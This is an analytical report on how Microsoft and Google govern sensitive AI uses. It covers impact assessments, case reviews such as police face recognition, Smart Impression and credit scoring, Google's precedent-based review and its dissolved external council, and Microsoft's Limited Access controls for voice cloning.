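Publication was only a partial safeguard. Under F2, teams had to tell customers about any remaining difference in allocation, but under F1 they only had to disclose differences in performance that might exceed a maximum they had set themselves. A team that set a higher maximum therefore had less to disclose. Requiring teams to publish every measured difference along with the target would easily fix this.

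### Whether the form helped teams foresee harm

When it released the Standard, Microsoft wrote that impact assessments "have proven valuable" in getting teams to explore the effects of their systems in depth, but it offered no figures. Others have found the form usable. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, released under New Zealand's Official Information Act, is based on Microsoft's template. But people may adopt a form because it is free and well organised, whether or not it helps teams find many harms.

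A proper test of the form would compare the harms that teams list with and without it, or check completed forms against the problems that appeared after release. Microsoft's reference guide reports neither. It mentions internal studies of how product teams understood the proposed requirements but doesn't give their results. It also lists the internal and external research that shaped the Standard.

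Some of that research concerns whether practitioners can use such documents. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with people who build AI systems, and many of its items became requirements in the Standard. The practitioners' involvement probably made the requirements more practical, but it is weaker evidence that the requirements reveal harms, since the practitioners may share blind spots.

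The guide cites two other studies, one of data scientists (Kaur et al., 2020) and one of people without technical expertise (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021). Microsoft concluded from them that its intuitions about what such people find intelligible can be wrong, so under goal T1 it required teams to test whether people can interpret a system's outputs.

A team's intuitions about who will be harmed may be just as unreliable, yet the Standard had no equivalent test for the list of harms. Reviewers confirmed on the sign-off page that team members with different expertise had contributed. Microsoft recommended talking to members of the affected groups but did not require it.

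The speech-to-text failure suggests that this gap mattered. Outside academics exposed the problem, and Microsoft needed a sociolinguist to understand the differences in speech behind it. An engineer asked to name the groups at risk could easily have missed them. Microsoft concluded that it should bring experts in early, but F1 only recommended consulting them.

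## Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review, from report to decision

When Microsoft employees reported a Sensitive Use, the case went to a separate review, which could add conditions to the project or stop it. Microsoft said in 2021 that it needed a process for unclear situations because it could not write rules in advance for every one.

### Two versions of the process

Microsoft's documents give the start of the review as 2017, 2018 or 2019. The 2017 date probably refers to the criteria for a sensitive use, which a working group of the Aether Committee proposed that year, according to Eric Horvitz's website. Aether carried out its first reviews in 2018, and the Office of Responsible AI took over the process in 2019.

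Aether's Sensitive Uses working group was the first to discuss hard cases, and it took novel or especially difficult ones to the full committee. The committee could then consult Microsoft's senior leadership team, often giving it several options and the tradeoffs of each. According to a Microsoft training module, the senior leaders made the decision on novel, high-impact cases.

By 2023, when Microsoft described the process in *Governing AI*, a dedicated team in the Office of Responsible AI ran the reviews.

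| Step | Earlier arrangement | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Report | An employee uses a central tool, which sends the case to the local Responsible AI Champion | Employees must report the case to the Office's Sensitive Uses team |
| Fact-finding | The Champion investigates with the Office and the project team | The Sensitive Uses team investigates with the project team and its Champion |
| Expert advice | Aether's working group, then the full committee | Individual specialists, and a Sensitive Uses Panel for novel or particularly high-impact cases |
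| Outcome | Recommendations, with senior leaders deciding the novel, high-impact cases | Requirements that the project must meet to go ahead, or a refusal |

The two arrangements overlapped for a time, since the training module mentions both the Office and Aether's working group.

The later arrangement gave the reviewers more power, since the Office's team sets requirements beyond those in the Responsible AI Standard, whereas Aether's experts mostly made recommendations. It is less clear who makes the final decision, because the Panel only advises and Microsoft has not explained what happens if the executive responsible for a product rejects a requirement. The company's Responsible AI Council is led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but *Governing AI* does not describe it as hearing appeals in individual cases.

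### From a report to a set of requirements

The employee who reports a case may be an engineer building a product or a seller talking to a customer. The reviewers first check whether the case fits one of the triggers for review. For example, Microsoft reported in 2024 that the team behind Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, noticed early in development that its product might qualify. The team was completing its impact assessment with help from its Champion at the time. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that the tool met the criteria and began a review.

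The reviewers then read the impact assessment and the product documentation, and talk repeatedly with the project team. They need to know what happens to people when the system fails or someone misuses it, and whether the technology is ready for this particular use. Microsoft learned from its early cases that teams also had to test systems under working conditions, because good laboratory results were not enough to show that a system was ready.

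Next, the reviewers look for guidance from earlier cases. If Microsoft has already decided a similar case, they can apply that decision without deliberating again. This saves time and makes it more likely that two teams with the same problem get the same answer. But it can be difficult to decide which cases are similar, because a bank's chatbot and a hospital's may use the same model and still need different safeguards.

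If earlier cases do not settle the matter, the reviewers ask specialists. The Panel includes people from engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and the departments that deal with customers. *Governing AI* lists lawyers, machine learning engineers and former diplomats among the Office's own team.

At the end of the review, the project team receives requirements specific to its product. These can include technical changes, training for the people who will use the system, or a narrower scope. For Custom Neural Voice, which produces synthetic copies of a person's voice, the requirements included restricting who could buy the service.

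Microsoft has published more detail about later cases. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The review identified a risk that a draft would include findings the radiologist had never made. To meet the resulting requirements, the product team left the feature off by default, displayed a notice that the radiologist had to check the draft, and blocked any draft from entering a patient's record until the radiologist had signed off on it.

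More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. Microsoft presents these figures as a success. They could mean that the drafts were good, or that busy radiologists had stopped checking them closely, in which case the main safeguard was failing. Practising radiologists also evaluated the tool's errors before each release, which is a better check, but Microsoft does not give the error rates they found.

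### The police and prison case

The best-documented early case comes from Microsoft's training module. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition for traffic stops, prison check-in and identity checks inside the prison.

A Champion assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the account's sales staff, and the customer. They decided that all three uses needed expert advice and sent them to Aether's working group, which made a separate decision on each.

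The group decided that Microsoft should not support the traffic stops. It called the use "premature" because neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm from the software's mistakes. Microsoft doesn't explain what it meant by the ecosystem, but elsewhere it has cited the lack of laws on face recognition. The module also warns that identifying people in uncontrolled settings can lead to wrongful arrests, and that the software is more likely to misidentify women and minorities.

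For the two prison uses, the group allowed Microsoft to design and develop a proof of concept, meaning a trial version, under four conditions:

- People had to keep appropriate control over the system.
- The customer and Microsoft had to be able to give each other feedback.
- The customer had to train the staff who would work with the system.
- The customer had to come back to Microsoft before deploying it for anything else.

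The same technology could be acceptable in one setting and not in another partly because false matches become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If a guard uses it to compare a prisoner with the one photograph on that prisoner's file, this kind of error will be very rare. But suppose a police officer compares each driver with a database of 10,000 suspects. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for an innocent driver is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5 percent.

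A prison also has steadier lighting and a known population, and its staff can check a doubtful match against other records before acting on it. The decision to allow the prison uses is therefore easy to defend on accuracy, but harder to defend on consent, because prisoners cannot realistically refuse to take part in a trial. None of the four conditions addresses consent or sets a minimum accuracy for women or minorities, although the higher error rates for these groups were among the reasons against the use in traffic stops. Microsoft has not reported how the trial went.

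### How the account compares with Smith's statements

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke about similar decisions at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* and Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) carry the same Reuters story about his remarks, so they count as one report.

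Smith said that Microsoft had refused a California law enforcement agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. He also said that it had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, because the environment was limited and the technology would improve safety there. His account matches the training module on the main points but differs from it in several ways.

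Smith did not say that the two decisions concerned the same customer, and Microsoft declined to name the customers it had turned down. A single customer is plausible, since county sheriffs in California commonly run both patrols and jails. But Microsoft has since described the patrol customer as a local police department, and such departments rarely run prisons. The module may also have combined two cases to make a better teaching example.

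The accounts also differ on what the agency wanted to do at traffic stops. The module first describes the use as checking drivers' identities, which could mean comparing a driver with the photograph on a licence, but later refers to identifying "persons of interest". Smith said more specifically that the agency wanted to scan the face of anyone it pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. That is the riskier kind of search in the calculation above, which makes the refusal easier to understand.

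The accounts also differ on who ended the project. Smith recalled telling the agency that "this technology is not your answer", and Microsoft wrote in 2021 that it had turned down the deal. According to the training module, Microsoft explained the problems and the customer then "decided not to pursue that scenario". These descriptions can both be true of the same conversation, but a company that recorded such cases as withdrawn by the customer would report fewer refusals than one that recorded them as declined.

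The dates do not quite fit either. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that it had drawn a red line for this use "as early as 2018". But the module's account of the case includes the Office of Responsible AI, which did not exist until 2019, and the Champions programme, which Microsoft's 2025 transparency report dates to 2020. If the case was the California one, Microsoft probably retold it using roles it created later. The module is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft decided and why than of who did what.

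Smith said at Stanford that Microsoft had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political freedom, had classed as not free. He said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. The report of his remarks does not mention whether this deal went through the Sensitive Uses review.

The limit Microsoft set in 2018 was narrow. According to VOA, in December 2018 the company promised to be open about the shortcomings of its face recognition but did not rule out selling it to police. It did not rule out sales to US police departments, pending a national law, until June 2020. Vanian (2020) reports in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that Smith made that pledge a day after Amazon announced a one-year pause and in the same week that IBM left the market.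 The timing suggests that the review settled the single case, while outside pressure did more to produce the general ban.

### How many cases Microsoft reviewed

Microsoft has published several totals since 2021. The monthly averages in this table are calculated from those totals and are approximate because Microsoft rounds its figures.

| Period | Published figure | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
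| July 2019 to mid-January 2021 | Over 200 reviews | About 11 |
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600 reviews | About 13 |
| July 2022 to May 2023 | Almost 150 reviews | About 14 |
| 2023 | 300 submissions | 25 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 reviews | About 38 |

Microsoft noticed an increase after March 2020, when its teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against the effects of Covid-19. After that, the rate of reviews barely changed. Subtracting the first and third rows from the second leaves about 250 reviews between mid-January 2021 and June 2022. That is roughly 14 a month, the same as in the following 11 months.

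The average pace of reviews in the 11 months to May 2023 was only about 9 percent higher than in the three years before, and rounding could account for much of that increase. This gives little support to Smith's claim, in his foreword to *Governing AI*, that the pace "has quickened to match the pace of AI advances". Microsoft was preparing and launching its AI-assisted Bing search engine during those 11 months, so one might have expected a sharper rise.

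The number later rose. Microsoft counted 300 submissions in 2023, nearly 70 percent of them about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. A submission does not necessarily lead to a completed review, since the reviewers may find that the case meets no trigger. If the two counts measured the same thing, reviews would have had to average about 33 a month from June 2023 onwards, up from about 14.

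Microsoft reported that 77 percent of cases in 2024 involved generative AI, but its account of the programme gave no total for that year. According to its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews in the year to June 2026, a monthly rate nearly three times that of 2022–23, and over 30 percent of them concerned AI agents. In the same year, the company conducted nearly 2,500 separate pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, so most of its AI reviews now take place outside the Sensitive Uses programme.

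### What the totals leave out

Microsoft has not published how many of these cases it refused, changed or approved as submitted. Horvitz's website confirms that reviews led the company to decline some customer deals and limit others, but gives no numbers. Readers therefore cannot tell from the case totals whether the review was strict.

Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that reviewers approved almost everything, that sellers had stopped proposing deals they expected Microsoft to reject, or that reviewers fixed most problems by changing the product. To tell these apart, an outsider would need a sample of cases showing the original proposal, the requirements and the product Microsoft eventually released.

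In 2023, Microsoft employed nearly 350 people to work on responsible AI, but it did not say how many of them reviewed Sensitive Uses cases. Fourteen cases a month might be manageable for 30 reviewers but not for three. Without knowing the size of the team or the length of a typical review, readers cannot tell whether the threefold rise since then reflects a larger programme or less time for each case.

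The examples Microsoft chooses to publish are also unrepresentative. Apart from the face recognition deals, nearly all are products that it improved and then released, such as Copilot for Security and Smart Impression. They show that a review can improve a product, but a company has good reasons not to publicise cases where reviewers and a product team disagreed or a safeguard later failed.

### Cases that nobody reports

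The review's main weakness, shared by any process with an open trigger, is that it starts only when somebody reports a case. In the police case, a seller who saw the traffic stops as ordinary identity checks could have closed the deal without any of the experts hearing about it. Microsoft has tried to deal with this through training, local advisers and its impact assessment form.

More than 145,000 Microsoft employees took a course in 2020 that covered the Sensitive Uses process, and by the end of 2023, 99 percent of employees had completed a responsible AI module in the company's annual ethics training. But completion rates only measure attendance. A test that gave employees short descriptions of projects and counted how many they correctly reported would be more informative, but Microsoft has not published one.

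Microsoft handled about 130 reviews a year around 2020, or roughly one for every 1,100 employees who took the course. This may be a reasonable number, since most employees don't build or sell risky AI. But a typical employee would almost never report a case, and people tend to forget procedures they never use.

Responsible AI Champions can help with that, because they see many more projects than an ordinary engineer and know what the reviewers look for. They can also hear about a project long before the central office does. But the leaders of their own part of the company appoint them, which could make it uncomfortable for them to hold up an important launch.

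The impact assessment is probably the strongest of the three measures, because it does not rely on anyone thinking of the review unprompted. A team can still answer the form's questions about the triggers wrongly, but it has to do so in writing. Copilot for Security reached the reviewers through its impact assessment.

The form helps less with sales. A seller who offers an existing product to a new customer is not building a system, and may have no new form to fill in even if the customer's plans are far riskier than those the product team had in mind. In the year to June 2026, staff who build custom solutions for customers submitted about 30 percent of all cases reviewed, after Microsoft gave them extra support. The company has not published a comparable share for earlier years, so it is unclear whether such cases used to be rarer or went unreported.

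According to Microsoft, it reviewed a use only when its own personnel were involved in developing or deploying the system. A customer could buy a general face recognition service online and build a police product with it without speaking to anyone at Microsoft, so no employee would know to report it. Microsoft later closed part of this gap by making customers apply for its more sensitive services.

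Microsoft could estimate how many cases it misses by auditing a random sample of unreported projects. If 10 of 500 sampled projects met a trigger, for example, about 2 percent of all unreported projects probably should have gone to review. *Governing AI* lists auditing as one layer of the company's AI governance, but Microsoft has not published such an estimate.

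## Google's AI Principles review and its use of precedent

Google also had staff review individual AI projects, but gave them less specific criteria than Microsoft's three triggers. Reviewers compared each project with the AI Principles and then with Google's decisions in similar cases. *The AI Principles Review Process*, Google's one-page summary, calls this "similar to a case law process". The review covered research papers, datasets and partnerships as well as products and customer deals.

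### From three groups to three tiers

In December 2018, six months after publishing the principles, Google described three groups of reviewers. The Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and made the first assessment of each project. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technology and its applications. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases and any decision that affected several products.

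According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the senior experts gave advice and also had the authority to decide whether a product or technology could launch.

By 2021, Google had reorganised the system into three tiers. The first was the product teams, which included specialists in privacy, user experience and preventing abuse. The second was the Responsible Innovation team and specialised bodies, such as a Health Ethics Committee created in 2020 and two committees in Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations. The third was the executive council, called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), whose members rotated. Google no longer listed the senior experts as a separate group, and the specialised committees had probably taken over much of their role.

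A committee that includes doctors and bioethicists is better placed than a general committee to judge a diagnostic tool. But when several committees make decisions, they can easily contradict one another. Google's central team tried to prevent this by keeping a library of past cases and having its own reviewers join Cloud's reviews.

### What happened in a review

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) illustrates the steps with a case. Early in 2020, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, identified five ways to fool software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The Google researcher asked for a review before publishing the results. At this first stage, called intake, the central team picked out the principles that applied to the project.

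Google's reviewers then analyzed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. The worst outcome for this paper was that forgers would use it to evade detection, but it could also help developers fix the weaknesses in their detectors. For some projects, reviewers also consulted outside references, such as Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index.

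The reviewers then looked for precedents. In 2019 Google had reviewed a research paper on a text-to-speech system that could adapt to a new voice with much less data than usual. It approved the paper, partly because the system needed high-quality recordings and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. But Google decided not to release the code or the models, which someone could have used to impersonate people. In the deepfake case, Google also published the paper and withheld the model. Google does not say whether the reviewers relied on the earlier decision.

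The last two steps were the verdict and the adjustment (changes to reduce the harm). The one-page summary puts the verdict first, while Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry, puts the adjustment first. The order probably varied, because reviewers and project teams worked through problems in several rounds. Managers approved the agreed changes, which then became part of the product plan.

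Google could also loosen a restriction as evidence came in. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the review of Imagen and Parti, two models that create pictures from written descriptions. Google at first blocked them from depicting people, even in internal tests. Testers were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google began to allow pictures of people as long as their faces were not photorealistic, but it did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes.

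In 2022 the central team also defined risk more formally, as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Suppose one feature causes a minor annoyance once in every 1,000 uses, and another contributes to a wrongful arrest once in every million. If reviewers rate the arrest as 1,000 times worse than the annoyance, the two features are equally risky. If they rate it as 100,000 times worse, the feature that contributes to the arrest is 100 times riskier. Reviewers who use the formula have to state their assumptions, but the result still depends on their judgment of how bad each harm is.

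Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a product. This makes sense for a tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease, since patients may suffer without it. But almost any team can argue that people would be worse off without its product.

### Whether teams had to ask for a review

For most teams, the review was voluntary. Google told its staff that any employee could request one, and its 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* still said that a team "can request" a review before launch. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reports that this guidance was not mandatory for most teams, although every project had to go through a privacy review. A team at Google could therefore release an AI feature without having it checked against the principles. Microsoft, by comparison, required an impact assessment for every AI system.

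Google partly made up for this by having its central team check planned research, products and customer deals for risky projects that should have a formal review. This could catch projects whose teams did not come forward, but how well it worked depended on how much of this work a small team could examine.

Tracy Frey, who led this work at Google Cloud, described a stricter rule in Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020). She said that "anything that we feel may be in conflict with those principles" would undergo a review. By her account, a review was required only once someone at Google suspected a conflict with the principles.

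The rules became stricter over time. In 2021 the ATRC required a full review before the launch of any large language model. By February 2025, Google was describing "clear requirements" and leadership reviews for both models and applications (Google, 2025). This suggests that some form of review had become compulsory, though possibly not for every team.

### Google Cloud's two committees

Google Cloud needed its own review process because customers used its AI in ways that Google did not control. One of its committees reviewed the products that Cloud's AI unit built for general sale. The committee studied each product's social setting, assessed the opportunities and harms under every principle, and discussed them in a live meeting. Each review resulted in a plan for changes to align the product with the principles.

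The other was the committee of four senior executives that reviewed custom projects for individual customers early, before Google had committed to them. The four had to be unanimous to approve or refuse a project, so any one member could block either decision. The committee escalated cases as needed, presumably including those on which the four could not agree.

Reuters described the deal committee differently in a 2021 story, which Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control*. Reuters reported that about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed potential deals in a committee known internally as "Lemonaid". The other committee was called "Iced Tea". The four executives may have made the decisions while the others advised, or Google may have shrunk the committee. Google's 2020 report refers to a "clear quorum structure" for deals, which would make more sense for a group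 of 20 than for one of four.

Google Cloud sometimes involved the customer in a review. It described a joint process with HSBC, which was also developing its own review process. Google reported that HSBC was impressed by the rigour of the analysis, but Google was promoting its services.

### How Google came to refuse credit scoring

Google's decisions on lending are the clearest example of one case building on another. The company had worried about unfairness in credit scoring since 2017. In 2019 Cloud's product committee considered building a product to assess creditworthiness and decided against it, because a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee reconsidered the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

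The deal committee still considered several custom projects during 2020, judged each on its particular use, and turned down "many". Google's wording implies that it did not turn down all, so some may have gone ahead.

In September 2020, a financial services company asked Google Cloud for help deciding whom to lend to. The company believed AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. But after weeks of discussion, the deal committee voted unanimously against the project in October, Frey told Reuters.

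The committee worried mainly that the system would have to learn from past lending. If lenders had unfairly refused people from one neighbourhood, for example, the records would contain few repaid loans from there, and the system might rate new applicants from there as risky.

The committee also adopted a general policy of declining financial services deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve such concerns. Google described the policy as a pause on custom work across all of Cloud, and reported in 2021 that it was still in force. The committee told the sales team that it hoped to develop credit applications once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

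Early decisions seem to have guided later reviewers without binding them. The product committee had rejected credit scoring twice by mid-2020, yet the deal committee still spent weeks on a similar proposal that autumn. The new review had some justification, because a custom system for one lender might use better data or leave more decisions to people. Once the policy existed, a salesperson could turn down such a request immediately.

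Google refused the work for ethical reasons, even though it wanted to enter the market. But it gave up only possible future income, which is easier than closing a profitable service. The pause, as Google describes it, also covered only custom work, so a bank could presumably still use Google's general tools to build its own credit model. The customer could also go to another supplier. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on discrimination by financial algorithms, told Reuters that companies asked to sacrifice profit for social goals worry about their competitors, and argued that this was why regulation was needed.

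### Decisions on faces and emotions

In 2018, Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed that the company not sell a general-purpose face recognition API, which would have let customers' software use Google's to identify people for almost any reason. The ATRC agreed to hold it back until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions", and advised the team to build narrower products instead.

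The first of these was the Celebrity Recognition API. Media companies wanted to use it to search their large video archives for famous people. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit, which warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance. Google adopted BSR's recommendations. It limited the service to vetted customers and professionally produced content, wrote a narrow definition of "celebrity", and let celebrities opt out. The ATRC then approved the release.

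Customers could not add anyone to the list of faces, even for private use, and this was probably the most effective safeguard. A police force with access could not upload photographs of protesters and search for them. Contract terms, by contrast, work only if the customer obeys them or Google catches a breach. The opt-out is a weaker protection because people can opt out only if they know about the service.

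Google did approve face recognition for the Nest Hub Max, a home device with a camera. The feature, Face Match, let family members each see their own settings. Google left it off by default and tested it for bias by gender and skin tone. After setup, the device matched faces itself, without sending the images to Google. Together these decisions gave later reviewers a more useful precedent than a simple ban. Reviewers could ask whether a new product searched for strangers or only for people who had enrolled, and who controlled the list of faces.

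Google started with a broader refusal on emotion recognition. In 2020 the ATRC held back new services that claimed to read people's feelings. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that one reason was that cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. That objection applies to almost any use of such software, whereas the concerns about face recognition depended much more on who was using it and why.

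The ruling also affected an older product. Since 2015 Google had offered a service that sorted photographs of people into four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The Iced Tea committee began reviewing it in 2021, months after Google had started blocking new emotion products.

### The external council that never met

Google had planned to add outsiders to this system. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). He named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

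According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), some AI experts immediately objected to the appointments of Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Gibbens's appointment looked insensitive after the protests over Project Maven, and critics of James cited her positions on LGBTQ rights. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reports that Google soon abandoned the plan. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said four days after Google announced the council that he would not take part, and Google staff started a petition the next day.

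Nearly 2,500 employees signed the petition for James's removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April Google dissolved the whole council. The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) notes that the members never met.

The council would have been a weak check even if it had survived. Walker had said it could report on whether a project broke the principles but could not veto it. Several experts told MIT Technology Review that this was a basic flaw. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, argued that such a group needs the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that companies develop so quickly. The council could still have shown outsiders how Google reasoned by publishing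 its own reports, but Walker's plan did not clearly promise this, since Google was going to publish the summary.

Google promised to find "different ways" of getting outside opinions. It has since consulted organisations such as BSR and the World Resources Institute on particular projects. Their advice can improve a product, as the celebrity case shows, but Google decides when to ask for it and whether to follow it. After ATEAC ended, only Google employees and executives decided cases.

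### The number of reviews and their outcomes

Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Its reports for 2019 and 2020 each refer to "hundreds" of projects, and its 2022 blog post refers to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Dave cites a company figure of more than 500 for 2023.

These numbers are hard to reconcile if they all count the same thing. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, or at least 500 a year even if they span all four years from 2019 to 2022. To do that many, the central team would have had to work at roughly its 2023 pace from the beginning, although it started with half a dozen full-time employees. The larger figure more likely includes reviews by Cloud and other product areas.

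By January 2024 the central team had about 30 people. If they carried out all 500 reviews in 2023, each person would have handled about 17, with roughly three weeks for each. That may be enough time to review a dataset but not a complicated product, and the team also had training and policy work to do.

A review had three possible outcomes: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Later in 2022 Google described non-approval as a "more holistic rework", which sounds less final. Most projects could launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. Common conditions were to test for fairness with people from varied backgrounds, or to publish a document describing a dataset's contents or a model's performance. These steps are useful, but they do not limit how people use the product.

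In the review's first six months, Google held back only "a small number" of uses. Dave reports that the review team later stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis software that could have produced deepfakes.

### Strengths and weaknesses of review by precedent

The best argument for using precedent is that it gives meaning to vague principles, as the credit decisions did for "unfair bias". Similarly, after considering several text-to-speech projects, senior executives adopted a company-wide approach that included not releasing the models openly. In 2022, Google drew on its case library and outside research to draft guidelines for its exclusion of some kinds of surveillance. Acceptable uses had to meet at least four standards from human rights law: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. These standards are still broad, but the original exclusion did not name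 any.

Precedent also promoted consistency, as it did at Microsoft, and Google could revise its decisions as the technology improved. Google looked at credit scoring again in 2020, which suggests that it did reconsider old decisions.

However, Google's precedents were harder for outsiders to scrutinise than case law. Courts usually publish their reasons, so lawyers can criticise a ruling and people can predict how the next case will go. Google kept its library internal and published only a few cases that it chose. An outsider cannot check whether two similar projects received the same treatment, or whether reviewers ignored an inconvenient precedent. Google had commercial reasons for some of this secrecy, since its cases involve customers' plans and unreleased products. But it could have published summaries without names, as it did for the refused credit deals.

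People harmed by a decision also had no way to appeal. Reviewers could escalate a difficult case to the ATRC, which helped settle internal disagreements, but a person whom Google's software had misidentified could not bring a case, see why Google had approved the product, or ask anyone independent to reconsider. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that ethics committees could work very well if they became transparent and independent, but he considered this unrealistic and favoured external oversight.

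Internal precedents also depend on the people who know them. In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office, and some members feared the team would focus more on protecting Google than on protecting consumers, according to Dave. In January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split the team, transferring about 90 percent of its staff to the group that fights abuse of Google's services. A spokesperson said the move would strengthen the work but declined to explain how Google would review AI projects, and some staff said they had not been told either.

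## Controls on customers: gated access, withdrawn products and client vetting

The reviews at Microsoft and Google could not control what customers did with a ready-made AI service. To apply their decisions to customers too, companies screened applicants, wrote restrictions into contracts, built limits into the software and stopped selling some products.

### How Limited Access works

Microsoft's main tool is its Limited Access policy. It covers voice cloning, speaker recognition and the features of its face services that identify people, and Microsoft later used it for GPT-3 as well. Microsoft describes a process with five parts:

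1. *Application.* The customer fills in a separate form for each service from a work email address. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal addresses and usually replies within ten business days.
2. *Eligibility.* Only "managed" customers, which already deal directly with a Microsoft account team, can get access.
3. *Declared use.* The customer selects its use from a list on the form. A customer whose use is not on the list can suggest it to Microsoft but cannot have the service for it.
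4. *Terms of service.* The customer agrees to terms that limit it to the use it selected. Microsoft may later ask it to verify its information again.
5. *Technical controls.* For some services, the software itself blocks certain actions.

Microsoft refuses any use of these services that is not listed on the form, whereas Google allowed any use that its list of excluded areas did not mention. Microsoft therefore does not need to foresee every harmful use, but it also turns away harmless uses it did not think of.

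Microsoft's eligibility rule screens customers by who they are, which is easier to check than what they will do. A managed customer has a known address, a contract and a business relationship to lose, so the rule should keep out anonymous fraudsters. It is much less useful against a large institution with harmful plans, since police forces and intelligence agencies are the kind of customer that has an account team. A small charity may not qualify, and Microsoft was not accepting requests to become a managed customer.

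### Custom Neural Voice

Microsoft developed this approach while working on Custom Neural Voice, its service for producing a synthetic copy of a person's voice. The technology could give people with speech impairments a natural voice but also produce fake recordings of politicians. Natasha Crampton told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith before the full release in February 2021.

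Customers first have to apply. Crampton said that a team including trained Responsible AI Champions had to approve each purchase. According to Microsoft's *Custom neural voice lite (preview)*, customers can upload recordings before they are approved, but they cannot train or deploy a professional-quality voice. Anyone can make a cruder demonstration voice from 20 to 50 recorded samples, but they need full access to use it in business.

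The speaker then has to record a script. For a Bugs Bunny character that talked to visitors in an AT&T shop, an approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines in a studio. According to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, the recording script includes a statement in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer is making a synthetic voice. Training can start only if software finds that the voice in that statement matches the voice in the training recordings.

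A fraudster with an approved account might collect hours of a senator's speeches. The recordings may be good enough to copy the voice, but the senator never read the statement, and if the fraudster reads it instead, the voices won't match. This check is the strongest part of the arrangement because it works even when the customer lies on the form. It could still fail if the fraudster forged the statement with another company's cloning software.

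In 2021 Microsoft described the comparison as a step that happens before training. In its later terms for this service, on the page *Limited Access*, the company only "reserves the right" to carry it out. The customer must still upload the statement, obtain the speaker's written permission, and tell listeners that the voice is synthetic.

The speaker's consent also does not determine how the voice will be used. An actor may agree to record a navigation system and later hear the same voice in a political advertisement. Microsoft controls this with a list of approved uses. The current list for Custom Neural Voice has nine entries, including entertainment, teaching, call centres and help for people with speech impairments, and Microsoft prohibits all other uses. A customer may create a voice for traffic announcements but not for news. An early code of conduct, quoted by Wright (2021), also banned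 imitations of politicians and government officials "even with their consent".

Keeping customers to the list is harder, because the voice-matching software does not check the text that the voices read out. Microsoft now adds a watermark to speech from personal voice, a newer feature that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. The watermark identifies the synthetic voice used, so it could help trace a fake recording, but only once someone suspects the recording and checks it.

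Microsoft has kept these controls as the technology improved. Voice cloning with a newer model requires the same application and recorded consent, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*. In August 2026 Microsoft told customers that they still needed Limited Access approval to use a custom voice in their call centres (Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026)).

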